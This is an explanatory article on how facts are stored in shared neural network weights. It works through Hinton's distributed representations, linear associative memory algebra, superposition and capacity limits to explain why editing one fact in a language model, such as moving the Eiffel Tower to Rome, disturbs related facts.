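# How knowledge is distributed across neural network weights, and the side effects of editing individual facts

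## Units, weights and what counts as a stored fact

Knowledge editing means changing a trained neural network so that it gives a new answer about one fact, ideally without changing its unrelated answers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues altered a small share of the six billion adjustable numbers in the language model GPT-J so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then had it complete sentences that did not repeat the new claim. The model completed a sentence about getting from Berlin to the tower with a train journey to Rome, and one about what stands across from the tower with the Vatican.

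Meng and colleagues say a good edit should override the old answer, bring related facts into line and leave unrelated facts untouched. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a visitor should now book a flight to Rome, and the country around the tower should be Italy. The Louvre should still be in Paris, and the tower's height should be the same. Many questions fall in between. The edit supplies a city but no street, so the model's mention of the Vatican was a guess, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models can produce plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence. The edit also doesn't settle whether the tower moved to Rome or always stood there, which changes the answer to a question about the 1889 Paris World's Fair, for which Eiffel's company built it.

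### Units, activities and weights

A neural network consists of simple computing elements, called units or neurons, joined by connections. *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience* (Hinton, 1992) describes each unit as putting out a single number at any moment, its activity, and each connection as having an adjustable strength, its weight. To compute its activity, a unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any total x to a number between 0 and 1. If two incoming activities are 1 and 0.5, and their weights are 2 and −4, the total is 2 − 2 = 0 and the unit's activity is 0.5. The activities of a group of units at one moment form an activity pattern, which is a list of numbers, or vector.

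Training sets the weights. Hinton's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 256 input units that register ink on a small grid, nine units in the middle and ten output units, one for each digit. The network has 256 × 9 + 9 × 10 = 2,394 weights. The trainer presents an image, compares the ten output activities with the desired ones and computes an error from the squared differences. Each weight then changes a little in the direction that lowers the error, in proportion to how fast the error changes as that weight changes. Back-propagation computes all these rates efficiently, working backwards from the output. The cycle repeats over many images.

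During training, the change to a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit that the connection comes from, so the weights leading out of an inactive unit do not change. An image of a 3 therefore adjusts only the weights leading out of units it activates. An 8 has ink in many of the same places and uses many of the same weights, so a change that improves performance on the 3 may reduce it on the 8. Ordinary training corrects this damage because it presents the 8s again. An edit to a single fact includes no such correction unless the editing method adds one.

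Activities vanish when the next input arrives, while weights stay. Whatever a network retains from training, it retains in its weights.

### Local and distributed representations

How the items in a network share its weights depends on how the units represent them. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter from 1986, contrast two schemes. In a local representation, each item has one unit to itself. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. Four units and four items are enough to show the difference, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one:

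| Item | Local pattern | Distributed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Louvre | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Colosseum | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Capitoline Museums | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the local scheme, the first unit represents only the Eiffel Tower, so adjusting the weights leading out of it changes what the network does with the tower without affecting the other three items. In the distributed scheme, each unit is active for two items. The first unit is active for the sights in Paris, the second for the monuments, the third for the museums and the fourth for the sights in Rome. The Eiffel Tower activates the first and second units, so changing the weights leading out of them also affects the Louvre, which shares the first unit, and the Colosseum, which shares the second, but not the Capitoline Museums, which share neither.

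The labels here are for convenience. Training doesn't require any single unit to represent something a person could name, and real patterns span thousands of units with graded activities. Hinton and colleagues favoured the distributed scheme because it uses a network efficiently and generalises automatically from one item to similar ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the chapter by Hinton and colleagues among the early attempts to understand what networks represent.

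### The inside of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token. Researchers who study editing now usually use the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

Suppose the input is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, takes information from the vector at one position and adds it to the vector at another. In GPT models, it draws only on the current and earlier positions. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector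 by one matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to the result and multiplies by a second matrix. Most editing methods change weights in these MLP layers.

Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that for a given position

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into probabilities for the next token. (Models differ in small ways. In GPT-2 the MLP layer receives the sum after attention has added to it, whereas in GPT-J the MLP layer works from the same sum that attention started with.)

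In the example, the next token depends on the vector at "of", and the embedding of "of" contains nothing about Paris. An MLP layer at that position has no access to earlier words such as "Tower", so only attention can bring over information about the tower or the city. Experiments are needed to find where along the route the city itself is added to the sum.

Far more MLP units also write to the stream than it has dimensions. Its vectors have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the 25th layer of a 50-layer model, the MLP units in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. All these units add to the same sum, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. *Where Is Uncertainty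 Observed?* (2026) states formally that the residual stream is the only channel between a transformer's components. An edit to one MLP layer can thus alter the final answer only by altering a sum that every later layer also receives.

### A fact as subject, relation and object

Researchers on editing usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). An edit replaces the object, turning (s, r, o) into (s, r, o*). *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this modification from injection, which adds a fact the model did not have. The distinction affects which existing facts an edit should preserve. A tower is in only one city, so Rome should replace Paris, but a person can have several siblings, so adding a brother should not remove a sister.

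The triple is the researcher's notation and is not written out in the weights. To test whether a model has a fact, an experimenter turns the subject and relation into a prompt and checks whether the model continues with the object. One prompt is weak evidence, since a model can reproduce a sentence by rote. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the published version of the Eiffel Tower work by Meng, Bau and colleagues, therefore distinguishes knowing a fact from merely saying it. A model that knows a fact gives the right answer under new wordings and in new contexts, without carrying that answer over to other facts. Calling a fact "stored" thus describes a regularity in a model's answers and assumes that something in the weights produces it.

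What people would count as one fact may also require more than one edit. Meng and colleagues report that the associations they edit run in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The triple also suits some kinds of knowledge better than others, and their experiments did not cover logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

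### Three ways to change what a model says

The simplest way to make a language model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is to put that sentence in the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the effect lasts only while the sentence is in the input. Retrieval-augmented generation works the same way, using a system that automatically looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues note in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) that it fails when the model misreads the retrieved text or the text is wrong. But when Cohen and colleagues tested whether related facts changed along with an edited one, stating the new fact in the prompt scored better than the three weight-changing methods they tried.

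Fine-tuning means further training on new text, with the same error-reducing procedure as before. The change lasts, but the basic procedure does not confine it to the intended fact. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on false statements such as the one about the tower, and the model learned the new answer every time. They then tested related subjects for which the old answer was still true, such as the Louvre, which is in Paris. The model preferred the false answer on about nine in ten of these prompts, compared with about one in six before any edit. Baser and colleagues add that fine-tuning scales poorly to large models.

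Knowledge editing also has a lasting effect, but it is meant to avoid changing unrelated answers. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as changing the weights to encode one triple while leaving the rest of the model's knowledge as it was. This goal distinguishes editing more than its methods do, since some methods are constrained forms of fine-tuning and a few attach an extra module without changing the original weights. Success in leaving unrelated answers unchanged is usually called specificity. Some papers call it locality, but Benz and colleagues reserve "locality" for the requirement that an edit change only a small subset of the weights.

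### Ripple effects and side effects

Researchers use the term "ripple effect" in two nearly opposite senses to describe what happens beyond the edited statement. Cohen and colleagues use it for the set of other triples that a model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. If the footballer Lionel Messi changes teams, for example, his league and country of residence may change too. The size of this set varies greatly. Moving Rome from Italy to France would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city, whereas giving the musician Prince another sibling would change little else. Ripple effects in this sense are desirable, and the usual complaint is that edited models show too few of them.

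*RIPPLECOT* (2024) follows that usage and presents a method for amplifying the ripple effect. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) instead defined it as "a side effect of model editing" and aimed to eliminate it completely. Baser and colleagues also use the term for unintended changes, including changes to facts with no evident connection to the edited one. A claim that a method "reduces ripple effects" could therefore describe a success or a failure, depending on the definition used.

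Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, keep both senses of the term. They call changes that should spread from the edit positive ripple effects, and disturbances to facts that should have stayed the same negative ones. The broad sense is more convenient. In that sense, a ripple effect is any change beyond the edited statement, and a side effect is a ripple effect that should not follow from the edit. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, one ripple effect is that it tells someone in Berlin to take a train to Rome to see the tower. If the model also placed the Louvre in Rome, that would be a side effect.

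Someone has to judge which facts ought to change with the edited one, because no measurement of the network can determine this. The judgement is often less clear-cut than it is for the Louvre. If an edit gives Messi a new team, his league almost certainly changes too, but his country of residence only probably does. Cohen and colleagues use handwritten logical rules for a fixed list of relations and check only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object, so they don't count wrong changes further away.

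## Hinton's account of memory in shared weights

A weight change made for one fact also affects other facts because a network does not store each fact separately. Hinton and colleagues gave this explanation in their 1986 chapter, decades before anyone edited a language model. They were writing about human memory as much as about machines, and their simulations used only a few dozen units. But their argument depends only on units, weights and patterns of activity, so it also applies to much larger networks, with some qualifications that they noted.

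### Memories that exist only while active

People can recall something from a partial description, even one that is partly wrong. Hinton and colleagues give the example of someone who is an actor, is intelligent and is a politician. A conventional computer stores each item at an address and needs that address to retrieve it. Without the address, the computer must search for the item that best fits the description. If any of the clues may be wrong, it can't rule out an item just because it fails to match one.

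When a network with distributed representations searches for an item, a partial description of the item switches on some of the units. Through their weights, these units excite or inhibit others, which act on others in turn, until the activities stop changing. If the weights are right, the network settles into the full pattern for the item that best fits the description. This pattern is stable, meaning that the interactions between units sustain it. To store a new item, the network's weights are changed so that the item's pattern also becomes stable.

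Hinton and colleagues write that "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere". The weights only make it possible to re-create a pattern when it is recalled. Since each weight helps to re-create many patterns, a particular memory has no identifiable location.

The same reasoning implies that remembering and inventing are not sharply distinct. Hinton and colleagues treat each active unit as a small feature of the item, a "microfeature", and each weight as a weak rule for inferring one feature from another. Any pattern will violate some of these rules, and it is stable if it violates them less than any slightly different pattern would. A stable pattern is a genuine memory if it became stable because the rules changed when that item occurred, and a confabulation if it is stable as a by-product of changes made for several other items. The network produces both by the same process, and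 the person remembering may be unable to tell them apart.

Transformers also keep no record that separates what they learned from what merely fits with it, although they don't settle into stable patterns. After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-J placed the Vatican across from it, which is a confabulation in this sense.

### Many small changes

If all patterns share the same weights, storing a new one could wipe out the old ones. Hinton and colleagues describe how to avoid this by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. All the changes help the new pattern, so their effects add up. For an unrelated pattern, some changes help and others hinder, so their effects mostly cancel.

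A change made for one pattern disturbs unrelated patterns less when it is spread over more weights. Suppose 10,000 units, each with an activity of +1 or −1, feed one output unit, and the aim is to raise the output unit's total input by 10 for one pattern. Moving each weight by 0.001 is enough, up if its unit is at +1 and down if it is at −1. In an unrelated pattern, about half of the units have the opposite activity, so the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by only about 0.1, one hundredth of the intended effect. With 100 units, each weight has to move by 0.1, and the unrelated pattern's total typically moves by about 1, a tenth of the intended effect.

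The protection is statistical and incomplete. Storing each new item slightly disturbs every other item, and these disturbances add up. Hinton (1989) reports in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that a Hopfield network, in which every unit connects to every other, can store about 0.15N random patterns with N units, so 1,000 units can hold about 150. If too many patterns are stored, interactions between them can create stable patterns that nobody stored.

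The other gap concerns related patterns. In the example with 10,000 units, if a pattern matches the trained one on three quarters of the units, its total rises by 5, half the intended effect. Spreading the change over more weights does not reduce that share.

### Apes and onions

Hinton and colleagues regard this spread between similar patterns as one of the most interesting properties of distributed representations. When the task is to remember unrelated items accurately, the spread is harmful, and they call it interference. But similar things usually behave alike, and then the spread is useful generalisation.

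In their example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas like onions. If the person then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, the three facts together suggest that a taste for onions is a quirk of chimpanzees, so the estimate for gorillas falls, though it may stay above where it started.

For a network to reach this conclusion by itself, the patterns for the apes must be more than roughly similar. Hinton and colleagues divide the units into two subgroups. Over the first, all apes have the same pattern, which represents the type. Over the second, each ape has its own pattern, which represents what distinguishes it from other apes. (Onions need a pattern too, and a network could not easily hold two patterns on the same units at once. The animal that does the liking therefore has one group of units and the thing it likes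 has another.)

When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, that fact alone usually doesn't show whether all apes like them. The obvious strategy is to change the weights from all the active units, which attaches the new knowledge partly to apes in general and partly to chimpanzees. Gorillas also activate the ape units, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions rises. When the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, the weights from the ape units fall again. This also weakens the original fact, because chimpanzees activate the ape units too. The network then needs more training on that fact before the weights from the chimpanzee units can carry it alone. If gibbons and orangutans did like onions, the changes to the weights from the ape units would reinforce one another, and the network would associate the taste with apes in general.

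In this scheme, an item can belong to several types, because any subset of the features can define a type. All apes might share one subset, for example, and all pets another that partly overlaps it. Types can also be nested, with the units for a general type forming a subset of the units for a more specific one. The most general types therefore use the fewest units, and the weights leading out of those units affect the most items.

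A single edit resembles the first onion lesson without any of the later ones that would push the shared weights back.

### The premises and their qualifications

The argument has three premises:

- Different items share units.
- The effect of a pattern on the rest of the network is roughly the sum of the effects of its active units.
- Learning about an item changes the weights that lead out of the units active for it.

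If all of them hold, a change made for one item also changes the effects of other items, and the change is larger for items whose patterns have more in common with the first item's. Hinton and colleagues discuss exceptions to each.

Two patterns can share units without interfering if they are orthogonal, which means that multiplying their activities unit by unit and adding the products gives zero. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two units, yet they are orthogonal because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Changing the weights in proportion to one pattern does not affect the total that the other produces. Hinton notes that a simple associative network whose input patterns are orthogonal and of length 1 recalls every stored item perfectly, even though each weight helps store many of them. However, such a network does not generalise, so learning something about chimpanzees would not change its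 output for gorillas. The number of such patterns is also limited, because a group of n units can have at most n patterns that are all orthogonal to one another.

What a network learns about one concept can affect another even when each concept has its own unit. In a purely local scheme, learning about chimpanzees would not affect how the network treats gorillas, so researchers who wanted such networks to generalise let activation spread from each unit to the units for similar concepts. Activating the gorilla unit then partly activates the chimpanzee unit, and anything the network has learned about chimpanzees and onions partly takes effect. Hinton and colleagues concede that this arrangement is hard to distinguish clearly from a distributed one, since in both a single concept activates many units. The main difference they see is that the local scheme keeps one particular unit for each concept,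 and that unit is easy to name.

Hinton later attributed much of the confusion to the terms "local" and "distributed". They describe how a network relates to a particular vocabulary, and one can always invent a vocabulary in which the same network counts as local. For example, a network that is distributed with respect to "Eiffel Tower" and "Louvre" may be local with respect to "sights in Paris" and "monuments".

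Hinton and colleagues describe their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Mental images and sentence structures would have separate modules, while two mental images would be alternative patterns in the same module. This division into modules is their answer to some readers who objected to distributed representations because neurologists have strong evidence that different parts of the brain do different jobs. Within a module, items don't have separate places, so finding the module that handles a kind of knowledge doesn't locate each item.

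The premise about sums holds only when inputs connect directly to outputs, as a toy vocabulary of three-letter strings shows. Each string begins with w or l, continues with i or e, and ends with g or f. Only "wig" and "leg" are words. Suppose each letter has its own unit, with a weighted connection to a decision unit that should come on only for words. No choice of weights will work, because "wig" and "leg" together contain the same letters as the non-words "weg" and "lig". The totals for the two words therefore have the same sum as the totals for the two non-words, so no threshold can have both words above it and both non-words below. Hinton and colleagues solve the problem by adding units that respond to the pairs "wi" and "le". With such units between input and output, similar inputs no longer need to have similar effects. How far a change spreads therefore depends on these intermediate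 units as well as on how similar the inputs are.

In a footnote, Hinton and colleagues mention that learning can change an item's own pattern instead of the outgoing weights, so that different units become active and different outgoing weights are used. This alters how similar the item is to others, and therefore how later learning will spread. If the pattern for the Eiffel Tower moved towards the pattern for the Colosseum, the tower might take on the Colosseum's city, but it would probably take on some of its other properties too. They add that working out how to change a pattern is generally much harder than working out how to change its outgoing weights.

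A new concept can also be stored locally or in a distributed way. A local scheme needs a spare unit that already has suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each with random connections to 10,000 others, the chance that even one unit connects to all six units in a particular set is one in a million. A distributed scheme instead represents the concept as a new stable pattern of activity across existing units. A randomly chosen pattern would need large weight changes to have the right effects, and those changes would disrupt other knowledge. Hinton and colleagues conclude that the best pattern for a new concept is the one that requires the smallest change to the weights.

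### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues also give a geometrical argument that sharing units is efficient. Suppose a network must represent the position of a dot in a square. A local scheme divides the square into small, non-overlapping zones and assigns one unit to each. With 10,000 units, the grid is 100 zones wide, so the network can distinguish 100 positions as the dot moves from one side to the other.

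Coarse coding uses large, overlapping circular zones scattered at random. A dot now activates every unit whose zone contains it, and the code for its position changes whenever it crosses the edge of a zone. As the dot moves across the square in a straight line, it enters and leaves every zone whose centre lies within one radius of the line. If the radius is a tenth of the square's width, that is about 2,000 of the 10,000 zones, so the code changes about 4,000 times. The set of active units therefore gives the dot's position far more precisely than before, even though each unit alone gives it less precisely.

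In general, for n zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions, the accuracy a follows

a ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹,

while the accuracy of the local scheme grows only with the kth root of n. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32.

The scheme breaks down if too many dots are present at once, because each large zone then contains several dots and the active units no longer show which combination is there. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest making zones about as wide as the spacing between dots. A further limit, which matters more for stored facts, is that nearby dots activate nearly the same units and so tend to have nearly the same effects. Coarse coding is therefore generally useful only if the right effect for an item is the average of the right effects for its neighbours. This is nearly always true for positions in space at a fine enough scale.

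The same principle works for items that are not points in space, with sets in place of zones. Each unit stands for a set of items, such as sights in Paris or monuments, and the network identifies an item by the sets it belongs to. Hinton and colleagues recommend choosing sets so that membership in one implies something about membership in others. For example, a sight in Paris is also in France and probably has signs in French, and a few weights can encode this for all such sights at once.

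### Facts that follow no rule

Many facts cannot be worked out by averaging similar cases. For example, the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, and the opening dates of similar towers are a poor guide to that date. Hinton and colleagues studied an extreme case, the link between a word's spelling and its meaning. Knowing what "cat" means does not help in working out what "cot" means. A network that maps spellings to meanings would therefore seem to need one unit per word to keep similar spellings apart.

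They show that it does not. In their design, units for letters feed a middle layer, and the middle layer feeds units for features of meaning. Each middle unit responds to a whole set of words, such as all the four-letter words with the same beginning, and supports every feature that belongs to any word in its set. A feature comes on only if all the active middle units support it. The features of the correct word always pass this test. A wrong feature passes only if every active set happens to contain some other word that has it. The probability of that is

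f = [1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹]ᵘ,

where p is the share of words that have the feature, w is the number of words in each set and u is the number of middle units active for each word.

Suppose each word activates 100 middle units and each middle unit responds to 200 words, so there are twice as many words as middle units. If one word in a hundred has a given feature, the chance that the feature comes on by mistake is about 5 in 10 million. If one word in ten has it, the mistake is almost certain. Arbitrary facts can therefore share units with very little interference if each feature of meaning is rare.

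Hinton and colleagues also trained a small version with 30 letter units, 20 middle units and 30 meaning units. It learned 20 three-letter words with random meanings and, after long training, gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing a single middle unit typically erased no word but slightly raised the error rate for several. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and 83 of these were exactly the meaning of another word. They compare these substitutions to a reading disorder in which a patient who sees "peach" may say "apricot". The network also relearned quickly after damage.

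The simulation is better evidence for shared storage than for efficiency. It had as many middle units as words, leaving room for one unit per word, so the case that sharing saves units rests on the formula. The network also learned its 20 arbitrary facts together, so training could correct any word that got worse, and the simulation did not test changing one fact afterwards without training on the other 19.

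### Networks that find their own patterns

The account so far does not explain where the patterns come from. What a network learns about chimpanzees carries over to gorillas only if their patterns already overlap, and someone or something has to arrange that overlap. Hinton and colleagues put the choice of patterns first among the difficult problems that remained.

A model that Hinton published in 1981 stored statements such as "Clyde, colour, grey", where Clyde is an elephant. Each of the three roles had its own group of units, and a further group linked them. Given two of the terms, the network settled on the third. Several statements shared one set of weights, and adding new ones required no new units. If the pattern of activity representing Elmer was close enough to the one for Clyde, the network would answer "grey" when given "Elmer, colour", without having learned Elmer's colour. Hinton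 specified the patterns by hand, so the model showed what a network can do with good patterns but not how it might get them.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) let a network learn its own representations. The task was to learn two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. The trees had the same structure, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Together they yielded 104 facts, each made up of a person, one of 12 relationships, such as father, aunt or nephew, and the person or people who stand in that relationship to the first. For example, Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer.

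The input used one unit for each person and one for each relationship, so it contained no information about which people were similar. The 24 person units fed a group of six units, and the 12 relationship units fed another six. The network had to learn the distributed patterns in these two groups. Both groups fed a central layer of 12 units, which fed a layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one for each person. Hinton trained the network by back-propagation on 100 of the 104 facts, in 1,500 sweeps through the whole set. By the end, it answered all 100 correctly, with output activities above 0.8 for every right answer and below 0.2 for every other person.

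Three of the six units that encoded people had taken on roles that are easy to recognise:

| Unit | What its activity mainly distinguished |
|---|---|
| 1 | English people from Italian people |
| 2 | The three generations, with an intermediate activity for the middle one |
| 6 | The two branches of the family |

No training example mentioned a generation or a branch. The network learned these features because they made the facts easier to express. Most of the units other than the first ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar patterns, much like two apes in the onion example. None of the six units encoded sex. Hinton suggests this was because each relationship word, such as "aunt", already determines the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds nothing. A unit on the relationship side did encode the sex of the answer.

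If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as the design implies, the network has 576 weights, not counting the units' thresholds, and each is used for more than one fact. The 360 weights above the two groups of six are used for every answer. The other 216 lead out of the input units, and each fact uses twelve of them. Six lead out of the person's input unit and are shared with every other fact about that person's relatives. The other six lead out of the relationship's input unit and are shared with every other fact involving that relationship.

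Hinton then tested the network on the four facts he had held back, repeating the training and test from different random starting weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. The right answers had to come from the features it had learned, because simple correlations between people would have favored wrong answers. In training, the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the right one.

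Eight test answers are a small sample, and family trees follow strict rules that most factual knowledge lacks. Hinton knew of no general theory of how a set of examples ought to generalise, and he considered back-propagation highly implausible as a model of learning in the brain. Still, his result shows that training alone can produce overlapping patterns that support sensible generalisation. Earlier demonstrations of such generalisation used patterns that an experimenter chose.

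Even here, the overlap caused the network to slightly activate the right answer's counterpart in the other family in all four test cases. Editing this network to give Colin different aunts would change weights that also produce the aunts of Alfonso, his Italian counterpart, since nothing in the weights marks the two families as independent.

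## The arithmetic of changing one association

A single weight matrix is enough to show how much changing one stored item affects others. Researchers call the matrix's input activity pattern the key and its output pattern the value. A matrix that stores key-value pairs is a linear associative memory, a kind of model that dates from the 1960s and early 1970s. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the side effects of a change can be worked out in a few lines of algebra.

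### The smallest change that stores a fact

Suppose the matrix W returns the value Wk for the key k, and an editor wants it to return v* instead. The change Δ must then satisfy Δk = v* − Wk. Many matrices do this. One row of Δ holds the changes to the weights leading into one output unit, and any part of that row at right angles to k makes the change larger without affecting the output for k. The smallest change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, therefore has every row pointing along k:

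Δ = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k).

Each weight changes by the error at its output unit, multiplied by the activity of its input unit and divided by k·k. For any other key k′, the output moves by

Δk′ = (v* − Wk)(k·k′) / (k·k).

The first factor is the intended change, which is the same for every k′. The rest is a single number, the overlap of k′ with k, so for a given edit, the side effect on k′ depends only on this overlap. What k′ stands for and whether its old value was right do not affect the result.

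The four sights from the start illustrate this. Their patterns were Eiffel Tower (1, 1, 0, 0), Louvre (1, 0, 1, 0), Colosseum (0, 1, 0, 1) and Capitoline Museums (0, 0, 1, 1). Suppose W returns Paris for the first two and Rome for the others, and an editor changes the Eiffel Tower's value to Rome. The Louvre shares one of the tower's two active units, so its overlap is 1/2 and its value moves halfway from Paris to Rome, which leaves the two cities tied and the correct answer lost. The Colosseum's overlap is also 1/2, so its value moves by the same amount, but it was already Rome, so it only moves further from Paris and the answer stays correct. The Capitoline Museums have no overlap, so their value doesn't change.

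The earliest associative memories used a simpler rule, which added the product vkᵀ to the matrix for every pair. According to Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988, in *Perspectives in Memory Research*), its main weakness is that stored items interfere with one another, especially if they are related. A better rule, the delta rule, first compares the output with the target and changes nothing if the output is already right. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) used it in a model of human memory. With a suitable step size, one step of the delta rule is exactly the smallest change described above. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, uses a weighted version of the same formula.

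### Four apes and the value of rehearsal

In the example of apes and onions, suppose each ape has three active features, two that all apes share and one of its own, and a single output unit represents liking onions. Then k·k = 3 for every ape and k·k′ = 2 for any two apes, so their overlap is 2/3. All weights start at zero.

| Lessons so far | Chimpanzee | Gibbon | Orangutan | Gorilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
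| Chimpanzee = 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Then gibbon = 0, once | 5/9 | 0 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Both lessons, repeated until both hold | 1 | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Orangutan = 0 added, all three repeated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/7 |

The first lesson sets each of the chimpanzee's three weights to 1/3. The gorilla shares two of these weights, so the network's output for it is 2/3, although the network has learned nothing about gorillas. The gibbon shares the same two, so its output is also 2/3. Correcting that to 0 subtracts 2/9 from each of the gibbon's three weights, which lowers the two shared weights to 1/9. The gorilla's output falls to 2/9, which is sensible, but the chimpanzee's also falls, from 1 to 5/9, although the network has learned nothing new about chimpanzees.

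That single correction is a small knowledge edit, which makes exactly the change the editor asked for but damages an older fact. Teaching the chimpanzee again repairs the damage but pushes the gibbon back up to 8/27, so the gibbon needs another correction. Each round of the two lessons shrinks the remaining error to 4/9 of its previous size. The shared weights settle at 1/5 each, the chimpanzee's own weight at 3/5 and the gibbon's own at −2/5. Repetition has moved most of the fact about chimpanzees onto the one feature that only chimpanzees have.

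Rehearsal protects only the facts included in the lessons. Rehearsing "gorilla = 0" alongside the new fact about chimpanzees would keep the gorilla at 0, but the gibbon and the orangutan would still drift to 2/5. Adding more counterexamples reduces this drift gradually. If the lessons include n apes that don't like onions, an ape outside the lessons drifts to 2/(2n + 3), which is still about 0.09 when n is ten.

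Protecting the other apes also makes the change larger. The sum of the squared weights is 1/3 after the first lesson, 3/5 once the gibbon is fixed as well, and 5/7 with the orangutan. It would be 1 if the chimpanzee's own feature carried the whole fact, which would leave every other ape at 0. So an edit without side effects exists here, but the formula for the smallest change doesn't produce it. An editor can look for it only by knowing which other keys to protect, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

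### Keys that have nothing in common

The keys for apes overlap because apes are alike, but keys for unrelated things also overlap by chance, as in the earlier example with 10,000 units. Suppose every entry of two keys is +1/√d or −1/√d at random, where d is the number of dimensions, so that both keys have length 1. Their overlap is a sum of d terms, each equal to 1/d or −1/d. The sum averages zero and has a variance of d × 1/d² = 1/d, so its typical size is 1/√d. In the language model Llama-2 7B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, that would be 1/64. One edit would move the value of an unrelated key by about 1.6% of the intended change.

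Choosing the keys carefully can remove this overlap only while there are no more keys than dimensions. Beyond that point, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known lower bound: among n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

When n is many times d, this is about 1/√d, so careful arrangement gains little over chance.

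A network might still benefit from some overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using a small artificial network that must compress a long list of features, few of them active at once, into a much shorter vector and then reconstruct the list. The network can give each of the most frequent features its own direction and drop the rest, or it can use superposition, which keeps more features than the vector has dimensions by storing them in directions that are not all at right angles. Superposition works better when features are similarly important and rarely active.

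An example with three features in a plane shows why it matters that features are rarely active together. Their vectors point 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, reading out all three gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, turns these into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active together, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the ReLU gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0.

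In a crowded space, many overlaps are positive, and a ReLU alone does not remove them. Liu and colleagues trained a version of the toy network and found that, under strong superposition, its error fell roughly as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. The error also grew in proportion to the number of features active at once. They argue that the ReLU does not alter the 1/d trend, which follows the squared overlap between vectors. They found a similar trend in the output vectors of four families of language models.

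### How much fits

Overlapping keys do not prevent a memory from giving right answers. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, count an association as stored if the output for its key scores higher with its own value than with any other value on the list. They take random keys and values and a matrix of d × d weights. The right value then scores about 1. With n associations in the matrix, interference gives each wrong value a random score of typical size √n/d, and the highest of n such scores is about √(2n log n)/d. The right answer stops winning when this reaches 1, which happens at

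d² = 2n log n.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that this is the exact limit as d grows, whatever rule sets the weights. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives a limit of about 630,000 associations, or more than 150 per dimension.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same threshold with methods from statistical physics. They also found that the simple rule of adding vkᵀ for every pair can store only a quarter of that load, measured by n log n. Under that rule, the scores of right answers vary widely, and some fall below the score of a wrong answer. The best possible weights instead put every right answer just above the highest-scoring wrong one. This uses the matrix efficiently, but it presumably leaves a nearly full memory with little room for an edit.

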